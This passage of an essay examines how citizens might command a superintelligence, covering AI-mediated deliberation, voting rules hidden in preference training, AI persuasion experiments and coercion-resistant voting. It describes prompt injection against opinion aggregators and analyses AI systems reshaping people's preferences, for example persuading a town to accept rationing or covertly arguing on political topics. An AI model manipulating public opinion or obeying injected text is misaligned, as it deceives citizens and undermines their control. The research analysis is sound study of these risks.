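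In a separate comparison, people preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, and they had no round of criticism to learn from, so professionals might have done better. But the machine finished in seconds, while the humans needed several minutes.

The process also changed people's opinions, increasing the larger side's lead on a question by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion whose members all took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge.

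Minorities had a fair influence on the wording. They made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. However, people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online assembly of 200 people representative of the British population. Support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. They found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But the assembly heard no experts, and the machine does not check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may agree on it.

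### From five people to a country

Five people can reread their opinions and see whether a statement reflects them, but nobody can easily do that with a thousand opinions, let alone 100 million. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests combining opinions in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would then combine these statements ten at a time, and finally combine the ten results. People could check each step, which is an advantage over a single summary of all the opinions.

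Using layers also creates a risk that a minority decides the result. If every statement sided with the majority below it, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters could decide the result, which is 216 people out of 1,000. With 100 million citizens there would be eight layers, and fewer than 2% of citizens could decide it. Seating people at random would make this very unlikely, but somebody would have to run the seating honestly.

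*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) aims to represent a population in proportion to its opinions with a short list of statements, rather than a single one. If 100 people are to have five statements, each statement should represent 20 of them. A language model reads everyone's survey answers, writes a statement that as many as possible of the people not yet represented would strongly support, and predicts how much each person would like it. If at least 20 of them would like it enough, the program adds it to the list and counts the 20 who would like it most as represented. When no statement would get strong support from 20 people, the program accepts weaker support and continues.

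If the model does both jobs perfectly, the list provably leaves no group of 20 people who would all rate some other statement at or above a given level while each rates their own assigned statement below it. In a test on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 people said that five such statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly".

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, showed that the guarantee weakens gradually when the model makes mistakes. They also limited the list's total length and divided the space in proportion to support, so a view held by nine people in ten gets nine-tenths of the words. This gives a fair picture of disagreement, but the statements may contradict one another. A superintelligence can't both build a dam and leave the river alone, so somebody must still choose between them.

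If an aggregator reads free text, attackers can also submit text that tells the model to amplify one view or suppress another. A successful attack could change the whole instruction, whereas a forged ballot adds only one vote. Gudiño-Rosero tested such attacks using data from a British deliberation and found that their success depended on how opinion was divided and on the rhetoric they used.

### What the laboratories did with public input

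In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI should follow. Participants used Polis to propose more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with wide support across groups into a "public constitution" and trained a research model on it. About half of it overlapped with the constitution Anthropic's staff had written, but the public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on the staff's version, and it showed less social bias.

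People disagreed about some basic questions, including whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. A method that keeps only points of agreement leaves that question unanswered, even though the answer would be among the most important instructions for a superintelligence.

Anthropic kept the final say. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. The paper rates projects from level 0, where an authority decides alone, to level 5, where citizens also decide when and how to hold democratic processes. It puts Anthropic's project at level 1 because the public only informed the decision. At level 3, the authority could no longer veto the result. Popular command would need level 5, since an owner who decides when to consult the public, and about what, is still in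 charge.

OpenAI published a similar exercise, called collective alignment, in August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found broad agreement. Where the two differed, it adopted some changes and put off or declined others. For example, participants tended to accept political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI did not make that change because of the risk of mass political targeting. That may well have been wise, but it means the company decided which of the public's disagreements to act on.

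By 2026 the consultations were larger but still not binding. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a project in which an AI moderator interviewed 81,000 people around the world. Some people at the Seoul workshop worried that such a moderator could influence the results, as Habermolt's interviewer can.

Team Mirai, a Japanese party that won eleven lower-house seats in February 2026, uses AI to aggregate citizens' views for its legislative work. Citizens describe a problem to its chatbot, which asks follow-up questions and drafts a proposal. The party receives the draft only if the citizen confirms that it is accurate, and a draft with enough support may become a bill. Many of the party's bills are small and uncontroversial. It takes no position on divisive issues and puts them to a direct vote, so it relies on AI mainly where people already agree. Its lawmakers still decide what to submit.

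### The voting rule inside AI training

Developers already combine many people's judgements when they train chatbots, usually without calling it an election. In standard preference training, people see two answers and pick the better one. A program then gives every answer a score $r$ that fits those choices as well as possible, assuming that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $z$ with probability

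$$P(y \succ z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}$$

The chatbot then learns to give high-scoring answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this training objective as a hidden ballot box.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the scores a model learns from people's choices between answers rank those answers by Borda count, an old voting rule. In a Borda election with three options, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to their second choice and none to the last. When the model fits the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted average win rate against the others must equal its real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer with the highest real win rate gets the highest score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer.

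Suppose 51 people rank three options A, B, C and 49 people rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. The Borda count gives

- A: 51 × 2 = 102 points
- B: 51 × 1 + 49 × 2 = 149 points
- C: 49 × 1 = 49 points

B wins easily. The fitted scores imply that about 67% of people prefer B to A, when only 49% do. B's defenders can reasonably point out that nobody ranks it last, while 49 people rank A last. Borda tends to favour such compromises. But citizens who expected majority rule would be surprised to learn that the system had followed the 49% who prefer B to A.

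Small changes to the procedure give the victory back to A.

| Change | Why A wins |
|---|---|
| Remove C from the options | A beats B by 51 to 49 |
| Record only the majority's choice for each pair | A wins both of its contests |
| The 51 pretend to like B least | A gets 102 points, C gets 100 and B gets 98 |

Removing C matters even though all 100 people prefer B to C. C could be a slightly worse copy of B, added by whoever drafts the options to help B win. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that language models constantly produce near-copies, so the number of paraphrases can affect which answer scores best. The Habermas Machine uses a voting rule that resists this. Halpern and colleagues also explain that developers often reduce each comparison to its majority choice before training, which replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland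 rule. This changes the winner in our example, though an engineer might regard it as cleaning the data.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of ranking avoids every such problem. Suppose there are at least three options and voters may rank them in any order. We might want the group to prefer one option to another whenever everybody does, and to choose between two options based only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that the only rule that meets both demands and always gives a consistent ranking is to copy one person's ranking, whatever everyone else wants. Borda breaks the second demand, as C's effect on A and B shows. No amount of computing power lets a superintelligence avoid the theorem, so somebody has to decide which demand to give up.

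One alternative is Nash learning, which trains a model to choose answers that no rival strategy would beat in a majority comparison. It picks A in the example. When majorities form a cycle, it chooses at random among the options, with calculated odds. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that this matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries. A random choice may be fine for a chatbot's answer, but many citizens would probably object to a lottery over whether to flood a valley.

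In practice, training can fail even when everyone agrees. Developers cannot give each possible answer its own score, so they use a formula that scores answers by their features. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, with a simple formula of this kind, training can score the answer everyone prefers below an alternative. The formula has to fit all the comparisons, and it may get the unanimous one wrong to fit the rest.

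### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons show which option people prefer but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to American colleges. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose 80 richer students rate its advice at 0.5 with the grant information and 0.6 without it, while 20 poorer students rate it at 1 with the information and 0 without. When asked to compare the two, students prefer leaving the information out by 80 to 20. But average satisfaction is 0.60 with the information and 0.48 without.

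Researchers call the resulting loss distortion, meaning the best achievable average satisfaction divided by what a method delivers, in the worst case. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that people choose somewhat randomly but pick the better option more reliably when they care more. A number $\beta$ measures how reliable they are. If $\beta$ is 5, a person who rates two options 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1 picks the better one 62% of the time, and a person who rates them at 0 and 1 picks the better one 99% of the time. They proved that if each person makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

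$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

For $\beta = 5$ this is about 2.5, so in the worst case the public gets only 40% of the satisfaction it could have had. Nash learning reaches this limit. Standard preference training can do about twice as badly when $\beta$ is large. Developers usually also require the trained model to stay close to the original, and the losses from standard preference training can then grow exponentially with $\beta$.

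*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential losses to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original model tends to give. Without that mismatch, standard training comes within a constant factor of the best possible result. This is reassuring for chatbots, but it may help less with a superintelligence, which would often have to choose among plans unlike any that citizens had compared.

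Asking each person for slightly more information would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the population's mix of preferences. Designers could then aim for the highest average satisfaction, or give extra weight to the people who would lose most. That choice is political, and citizens could make it themselves by voting on the rule before anyone collects their opinions.

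### Following what people would want

All these methods start from views that people have expressed. In 2023 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed simulating how citizens would deliberate on questions they had not yet discussed. Small groups of citizens would first discuss other questions of value with help from AI, and developers would train a language model on the records. The model would then simulate how such a group would discuss a new question and what the group would conclude. A superintelligence could consult this simulated assembly thousands of times a day.

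People could partly check this method by holding real assemblies on a random sample of the questions. If the simulation matched the assemblies on all 60 sampled questions, they could be about 95% confident that it was wrong on fewer than one question in twenty. That could still mean up to 1,550 mistakes a year on 31,000 questions. Close questions are also hard to test. If 55% of the public would support a measure after deliberating, two real assemblies of 151 people would disagree about a fifth of the time, so even a perfect simulation would often seem to fail. The sample would also be little help in judging how the simulation would do on a kind of question that had never come up before.

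Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had proposed a much more ambitious approach in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Following these wishes could keep us from making our moral mistakes permanent. Voters in 1800 might have instructed a superintelligence to preserve slavery, and we probably hold some views that our descendants will find just as terrible.

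Nobody can check the AI's prediction against a real assembly of people who know everything relevant and think a thousand times faster. The prediction also depends on choices within the method, such as what people learn first and which of their traits count as improvements. Two reasonable versions of the method could give opposite instructions, and citizens would have no independent way to tell which was right. Yudkowsky considered letting one person look at the predicted outcome and veto it. A referendum could be a more democratic veto, but voters would judge the outcome by the present-day views that the method was meant to improve on.

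Suppose the system concludes that people would want the dam if they reflected on it properly, but 60% of them then vote against it. The public is still in command if the vote prevails and the extrapolation is only advice. If the system follows its extrapolation instead, it is acting as a trustee, as some AI proxies do, and the public is no longer in command, even if the dam is a good idea. Citizens could knowingly choose that arrangement by adopting extrapolation as a standing instruction, but they would remain in command only as long as they could cancel it by an ordinary vote, without extrapolation.

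## When the servant shapes what the public wants

Even an honest vote means little if the superintelligence has already shaped the opinions behind it. Suppose a town complains about water rationing. The system can bring the town more water or persuade the townspeople that rationing is fine. If citizens judge the system only by how satisfied people are, they will rate both solutions equally, and the second may take far less effort.

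A system that only carried out precise orders would have little reason to persuade people. It would have a reason, and could act on it without disobeying anyone, if citizens gave it a standing instruction such as "keep people satisfied with their water supply", or if developers trained it to produce whatever people rate highly.

### Influence with and without intent

Preference shaping is any effect the superintelligence has on what citizens want or believe, and some of these effects are much worse than others. The clearest case is deliberate manipulation, as when a system that needs a yes vote on a dam might show people pictures of flooded villages without saying that the floods happened on a different river.

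Honest advice also changes minds. If a farmer asks what a proposed dam would do to her fields and the answer is good news, she may start to support it. Even a system that intends only to inform her can hardly answer without influencing her.

A system can influence what the public wants even if neither it nor its developers intend to. Suppose people give slightly higher ratings to answers that make large projects sound exciting, and developers train the system on those ratings. After twenty years, the country might be much fonder of dams than it would otherwise have been.

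Asking people what they want can change the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research suggesting that people often form their preferences while answering. They like a medical treatment better when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the odds are identical. They also come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their first preference was weak. Someone with no opinion on the dam could therefore form one while her AI proxy interviews her.

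### A model of changeable preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. At each step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$, a person is in a state of mind $\theta_t$, and the AI takes an action $a_t$, which can change both the world and the person. A person in state of mind $\theta$ would give that step the score $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$.

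Most training methods assume that a person has a single, fixed way of scoring. Once the scores can change, somebody must decide which state of mind judges each step. An obvious choice is to use the person's state of mind at the time, so that a system planning $H$ steps ahead maximises

$$U = R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)$$

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. He becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next step if the AI shows them to him, and returns to normal if it does nothing.

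| Who is judging | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

If the AI does nothing for $H$ steps, it earns $10H$. If it shows him conspiracy theories throughout, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, for a total of

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$$

Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and influencing Bob scores 0. Over three steps, influencing Bob scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and the gap keeps growing over longer plans. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore always turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he hates the idea at the start.

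Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where a person can change only once and never change back. If the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, then an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. A superintelligence following a standing instruction might plan decades ahead.

Making the AI more short-sighted doesn't reliably help. Clickbait earns a website more attention today but loses its readers' trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not.

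### Eight ways to keep score

Another idea is to judge everything by the person's initial preferences, so that the AI gains nothing by changing them. This works for Bob as he is now, and the AI leaves him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it will keep showing him the material, and if he later drifts out of his beliefs by chance, it will draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again every year may not help, because by then he will say he wants to stay as he is.

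Satisfying people's initial preferences can also make them miserable. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life. An AI that judged by his initial preference would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring an AI in all.

| What the AI tries to maximise | What it does to Bob | Main weakness |
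|---|---|---|
| His satisfaction at each moment | Influences him | It gains by making people easier to please |
| His judgement at the end | Influences him | Earlier objections don't count |
| His initial preferences | Leaves him alone, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Early preferences can become permanent |
| The preferences he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | It cannot help him improve on them, and may still influence him badly in other cases |
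| His satisfaction at each moment, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Often little is left for it to do |
| His satisfaction at the next step only | Leaves him alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | It misses long-term harm, as with clickbait |
| One set of preferences that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Improvements that every version of Bob prefers to inaction | Leaves him alone | It may find no such improvement |

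All eight can fail, either by allowing influence that people would not want or by being too cautious to be much use. Some failures appear only in the other examples, like Derek's.

Choosing a better option among the eight may not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudges while she is tired, but once energised she is glad of them and wants more. Many people would approve of the nudges and disapprove of what happened to Bob, but the two cases are mathematically identical. A formula that uses only the scores must therefore treat them alike, and telling them apart requires a judgement about which influence is good for people.

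### From Bob to an electorate

Carroll and colleagues think their model would extend easily to a whole society, with the public's combined preferences replacing one person's. Suppose citizens tell a superintelligence to keep as many of them as possible satisfied with their water, and they measure its success with a yearly survey for twenty years. Today 60% are satisfied.

| Plan | Share satisfied | Average over 20 years |
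|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60% throughout | 60% |
| Build a pipeline | 60% for ten years, then 80% | 70% |
| Persuade people to accept rationing | 40% for one year, while they resent the campaign, then 90% | 87.5% |

The persuasion campaign wins easily without giving anyone more water. A later vote would not expose the problem, because by then nine in ten people would support what the system had done.

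Scoring a superintelligence by the public's initial preferences would have served Switzerland no better. Swiss men rejected women's suffrage in a 1959 referendum and approved it in 1971. A superintelligence that judged every later year by what they wanted in 1959 would have had a reason to stop them from changing their minds.

Lock-in can also happen gradually, through assistants that are only trying to be faithful. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, all of Google DeepMind, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI. The AI keeps a picture of its user's values and updates it at a rate $\lambda$. It also pulls the user towards that picture with strength $\alpha$. Meanwhile, the conditions people live in keep changing, and people adjust to them at a rate $w$. If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, and we leave out chance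 and the influence of friends, the equations imply that people's values trail behind by a distance of

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

The distance would be $v/w$ without the AI, but it is eleven times as great if the AI pulls with strength 0.1 and updates its picture at a rate of 0.01. The model also allows what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. People use an AI more when it agrees with them, so they can keep relying on it after both have lost touch with current conditions. If everyone voted through AI proxies with outdated files, a whole country could fall into this trap.

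### When rulers can choose public opinion

In these examples the system changes opinion to please people. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, December 2025) presents an economic model of rulers who change it to get their way. The ruler in the model needs majority support for every decision and can win it through persuasion. Persuading a few people takes few resources, but the resources needed rise ever more steeply as the number grows. The ruler also doesn't know which policy will look best next year.

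If 90% of the public supports a dam and the ruler later wants to cancel it, the ruler must move opinion by 40 points. If support is 50%, the ruler needs almost no persuasion. Kunievsky proves that a single ruler who changes opinion at all will move it towards an even split, because a divided public takes little persuasion to swing either way.

Cheaper persuasion speeds this up. Suppose that moving a share $x$ of the public costs $25x^2$ and that getting the right policy is worth 1 to the ruler. If only the present decision matters, the ruler will pay to move opinion by up to 20 points, which is too little to overturn a 75% majority, since that takes a shift of 25 points. If AI cuts the cost to a quarter, the limit rises to 40 points and the ruler can profitably overturn that majority.

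Two opposed rulers who take turns in office have a reason to push opinion away from an even split. If each would pay to move opinion by at most 20 points, the one in power can raise support for a policy to 70%, and the successor will find it too expensive to reverse. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-locks". They become harder to reach as persuasion gets cheaper, because the safe level rises, in this example from 70% to 90%. In Kunievsky's longer simulations, when persuasion is very cheap, neither ruler can deter the other, and opinion again moves towards an even split.

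Popular command has no official ruler, so Kunievsky's model applies mainly to anyone who gained unofficial control of the system, though it could also apply to the system itself. A superintelligence with a standing instruction to prevent floods might need voters to approve building a wall one year and removing it ten years later. An evenly divided public would make both easier, but close votes are also the easiest to overturn. Kunievsky's result is mathematical and uses no data on real governments, and "polarization" in it means only that opinion is close to 50–50.

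### How well AI persuades people now

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with human persuaders. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They included the best of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

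| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place, but the AI still outperformed them. In a separate test with real money, AI persuaded people to give far more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did.

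The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

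An earlier and larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, found that developers can deliberately make AI more persuasive. In it, 76,977 people talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. Further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and better instructions by as much as 27%, but where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also reduced accuracy. One method had the model write at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one that another model predicted would change the person's mind most. Telling the AI about the person added less than one point. That is mildly reassuring, though a superintelligence would know far more about each citizen than a questionnaire reveals.

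AI also persuades people more effectively than campaign advertising. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. A video advertisement raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. In the second of the two experiments, the models' effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers measured these effects straight after the conversation.

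In all of these experiments, people had agreed to discuss a political topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary use. The study gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some voters' chatbots covertly argued against the user's views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other voters used a normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

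The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point. The margin of error on the covert result ran from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. A more sensitive measure that combined three questions did detect a small effect. The covert chatbot had few opportunities to make its case, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the message. But more exposure did not lead to more persuasion. People also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

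Velez and colleagues conclude that companies would struggle to persuade users both effectively and secretly. That seems right for today's chatbots, but citizens would come to a superintelligence under popular command with questions about the ballot, so it would usually have a chance to persuade them. They also couldn't easily switch to another one if they found it biased.

### How many minds would have to change

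Suppose 100 million people are about to vote on a proposal, with 52 million in favour and 48 million opposed. If two million supporters, or one in 26, changed sides, the vote would be tied, and one more would reverse the result.

If eight weeks of covert persuasion moved everyone by 1 point, the proposal would still pass by 51 to 49. If it moved them by 3.7 points, the top of the margin of error, the proposal would fail. Open conversations would be much more effective. If each one moved a person by 21 points, the system could defeat the proposal by talking to about 9.5 million members of the majority, fewer than one in five.

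Persuasion fades with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about three would remain, and the system would not quite reverse the result even if it talked to all 52 million people. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies with different questions. The danger seems greatest when people talk to the system shortly before they vote, which is also when most of them would want its advice.

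### Which influence is legitimate

A rule against all influence would forbid teaching people anything about the dam. Citizens need some way to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence, and political philosophers were arguing about this long before AI.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fox that cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when people stop wanting what they can't have without realising that the lack of choice changed their minds. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and he doubts that satisfying adaptive preferences is a good reason for a policy. The town that has learned to love rationing is a clear case. One test would be to give a randomly chosen district as much water as it wants for a year and see whether people there are willing to go back to rationing.

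The political theorist Lisa Disch argues that representation always helps to form opinion, because people often work out what they want in response to politicians and parties who claim to speak for them. She therefore judges a system of representation by whether it encourages people to object and responds when they do, not by whether it shapes their preferences. A superintelligence might do badly on that test even if it never lied, since few people can keep objecting to an opponent that immediately answers every doubt with several hundred words of evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the speed and length of the AI's messages may have left people less chance to think of counterarguments.

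The last of the eight scoring rules is stricter and permits a change only if people would accept it both before and after. An electorate would apply it by voting on a campaign in advance and again after it had taken effect. Voters might well approve a campaign against smoking both times. They would probably reject in advance a campaign to make them content with rationing, even if they were happy with it afterwards. The first vote is therefore the main safeguard, and it has to take place before the persuasion starts. The test helps only with planned campaigns, because an electorate cannot vote in advance on unintended influence.

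### Five possible safeguards

The simplest safeguard would be to forbid the system from discussing anything on the ballot. Because persuasion fades slowly, the ban would have to begin months before each vote. In the earlier Hackenburg study, between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. If citizens vote on 312 questions a year and the ban lasts five months, about 130 questions are off limits at any time. Citizens would lose their best source of information on almost everything that mattered. The system could also still influence them by talking about related subjects, as the chatbot did when it brought up basic income in conversations about the economy.

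Rival advisers would at least let people hear the other side. In every experiment above, each participant heard from only one persuader, so the results don't show how far two equally good ones would cancel each other out. If one adviser were better, its side would tend to win. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds the systems can decide which positions they will argue for. If one company supplied both advisers, it could leave out the arguments it disliked.

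In a direct test of speed limits, holding the AI to human speed and length cut its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, a little under a third. It was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and it could talk to all 100 million voters at once. A superintelligence might also be much more persuasive in fifty words than the models in the experiment were. Limits would probably work better alongside rules on accuracy, since they don't stop the AI from lying.

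Citizens could also separate the adviser from the executor, with one system informing voters and another carrying out their orders. The adviser would then gain nothing if people voted for orders that were easy to carry out. This works only if the two systems don't share a goal, so they can't be two copies of the same system. Citizens must also judge the adviser by something other than their own satisfaction, or it will again have an incentive to please them. They could score its forecasts against independent measurements. An adviser with an accurate record could still mislead people by choosing which facts to mention, and the executor could still influence them by neglecting the services it ran.

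The last safeguard measures influence rather than preventing it. Citizens could choose a random group to have no contact with the system and compare its opinions with everyone else's, much as Velez and colleagues compared the covert chatbot with a normal one. A survey of about 10,000 people from each group would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting a two-point gap, which is enough to decide a vote split 52 to 48. If the groups differed by that much, the country could postpone the vote and investigate.

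Such groups would be hard to maintain. A system that ran the economy would affect everyone's life, and people without direct contact would still talk to neighbours who had it. If opinions spread that way, the two groups would come to agree, and the survey would show no gap even though the system had changed both. As with two assemblies when only one hears from the system, a gap would not prove manipulation, so investigators would also have to read what the system had told people. Velez and colleagues similarly recommend that independent auditors repeatedly ask chatbots the same questions and watch for answers that become more political.

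Combining several of these measures would probably work better than using any one alone. On a hard-to-reverse decision, for example, citizens could vote once after hearing from the system and again six months later, with the system silent on that question in between. Much of its persuasive effect should have faded by the second vote, while people who had been convinced by good evidence could still look that evidence up. This would be too slow for 312 questions a year, but it might suit the few that people would most regret getting wrong.

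## Secure ballots when the servant could break them

Even if nobody has shaped what citizens want, somebody could still tamper with their votes. A ballot for popular command has to meet at least three requirements. It must let only eligible citizens vote, once each. Each voter must be able to check that the count included their vote. And no voter should be able to prove to anyone else how they voted, because a vote buyer would pay for that proof and a violent husband could demand it.

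It is hard to let people check their votes without also letting them prove how they voted. Suppose a public list shows that ballot 4,417 was a yes, and a voter has a slip with that number. She can check her vote, but she can also show the slip to someone who promised her $100 for a yes. Ordinary paper voting avoids this by giving her no slip. She marks her ballot alone, drops it in a box with everyone else's, and relies on observers to watch the box and the count.

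Nobody can watch an online ballot box in the same way, so cryptographers try to replace the observers with mathematics. An online system is end-to-end verifiable if voters can check that it recorded their own votes correctly and anyone can check that it counted all the recorded votes correctly. It is coercion-resistant if voters cannot prove to anyone how they voted, even if they want to.

### Helios and the trouble with receipts

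Helios, an online voting system used by universities and professional societies, is end-to-end verifiable. The voter's browser encrypts her choice and posts it to a public list, where she can check that it arrived. Several trustees, each holding part of a key, then decrypt the total and publish a mathematical proof that they did so correctly, which anyone can check.

However, Helios does not resist coercion. *TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2025) explains that simple verifiable designs in effect give voters a receipt. The information that lets a voter check her encrypted ballot also lets her show a vote buyer how she voted. The designers of Helios recommended it only for elections where coercion is not a serious concern, such as those held by clubs and student governments.

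Hiding voters' choices would not fully protect them from coercion. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2013) lists three other demands a coercer can make. If a public list shows who voted, he can order people not to vote. He can make them submit a random choice, which cancels out their real preference. Or he can take their voting keys and vote in their place. The paper's scheme, which dates from 2002, aims to prevent all three.

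### Voting with a fake credential

The scheme gives a voter under threat something worthless to hand over:

1. When citizens register, each receives a secret credential, which is a long random string. The registrar publishes an encrypted copy of it next to the citizen's name.
2. To vote, a citizen encrypts both the choice and the credential and posts them to a public list, through a channel that hides who sent them.
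3. A citizen under threat makes up another random string and gives it to the coercer as if it were real. She votes with the real one when he is not looking.
4. After voting ends, several authorities work together to remove all but one ballot for each credential. They use a test that reveals whether two encrypted strings match without revealing the strings.
5. They shuffle and re-encrypt the ballots and the list of registered credentials, so that nobody can trace either back to a person.
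6. They compare the two lists and discard every ballot whose credential is not on the register.
7. They decrypt the remaining ballots, count them and publish proofs that each step was correct.

A coercer can see that somebody posted a ballot with the credential he was given, but he can't tell whether the ballot counted. A citizen could sell ten fake credentials to ten buyers and still vote as she liked, so buyers would have little reason to pay.

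The main cost is the comparisons. If $n$ citizens cast one ballot each, the authorities may have to compare every ballot with every other and with every registered credential, which takes up to

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} + n^2$$

comparisons. That is about 1.5 million for a town of 1,000 voters and 15 quadrillion for a country of 100 million. Merino and colleagues estimate that Civitas, a system built on this scheme, would take 1,768 years to count a million votes. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) describes a newer design, Athena, whose work grows only in line with the number of ballots. It also reports that the removal of invalid ballots in the original scheme may leak information to coercers.

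The scheme also assumes that the registrar and most of the counting authorities are honest, and that nobody intercepts the credentials on their way to voters. It further assumes that the coercer can't watch the voter the whole time or see who is posting ballots.

Juels and colleagues also had to rule out write-in votes. A coercer could tell each voter to write in a particular random string of letters and then look for it in the results. An aggregator that published everyone's free-text answers would have the same weakness. AI proxies have a different weakness, because whoever runs a proxy knows how its owner voted.

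### Registering in a booth

Merino and colleagues try to make fake credentials practical by having citizens register in person, once every few elections. Each citizen enters a booth with a machine that prints credentials on paper, along with a pile of envelopes that each carry a random code. The order of events tells the citizen which credential is real:

- For a real credential, the machine prints its first code, then the citizen picks an envelope and scans it, and the machine prints the rest.
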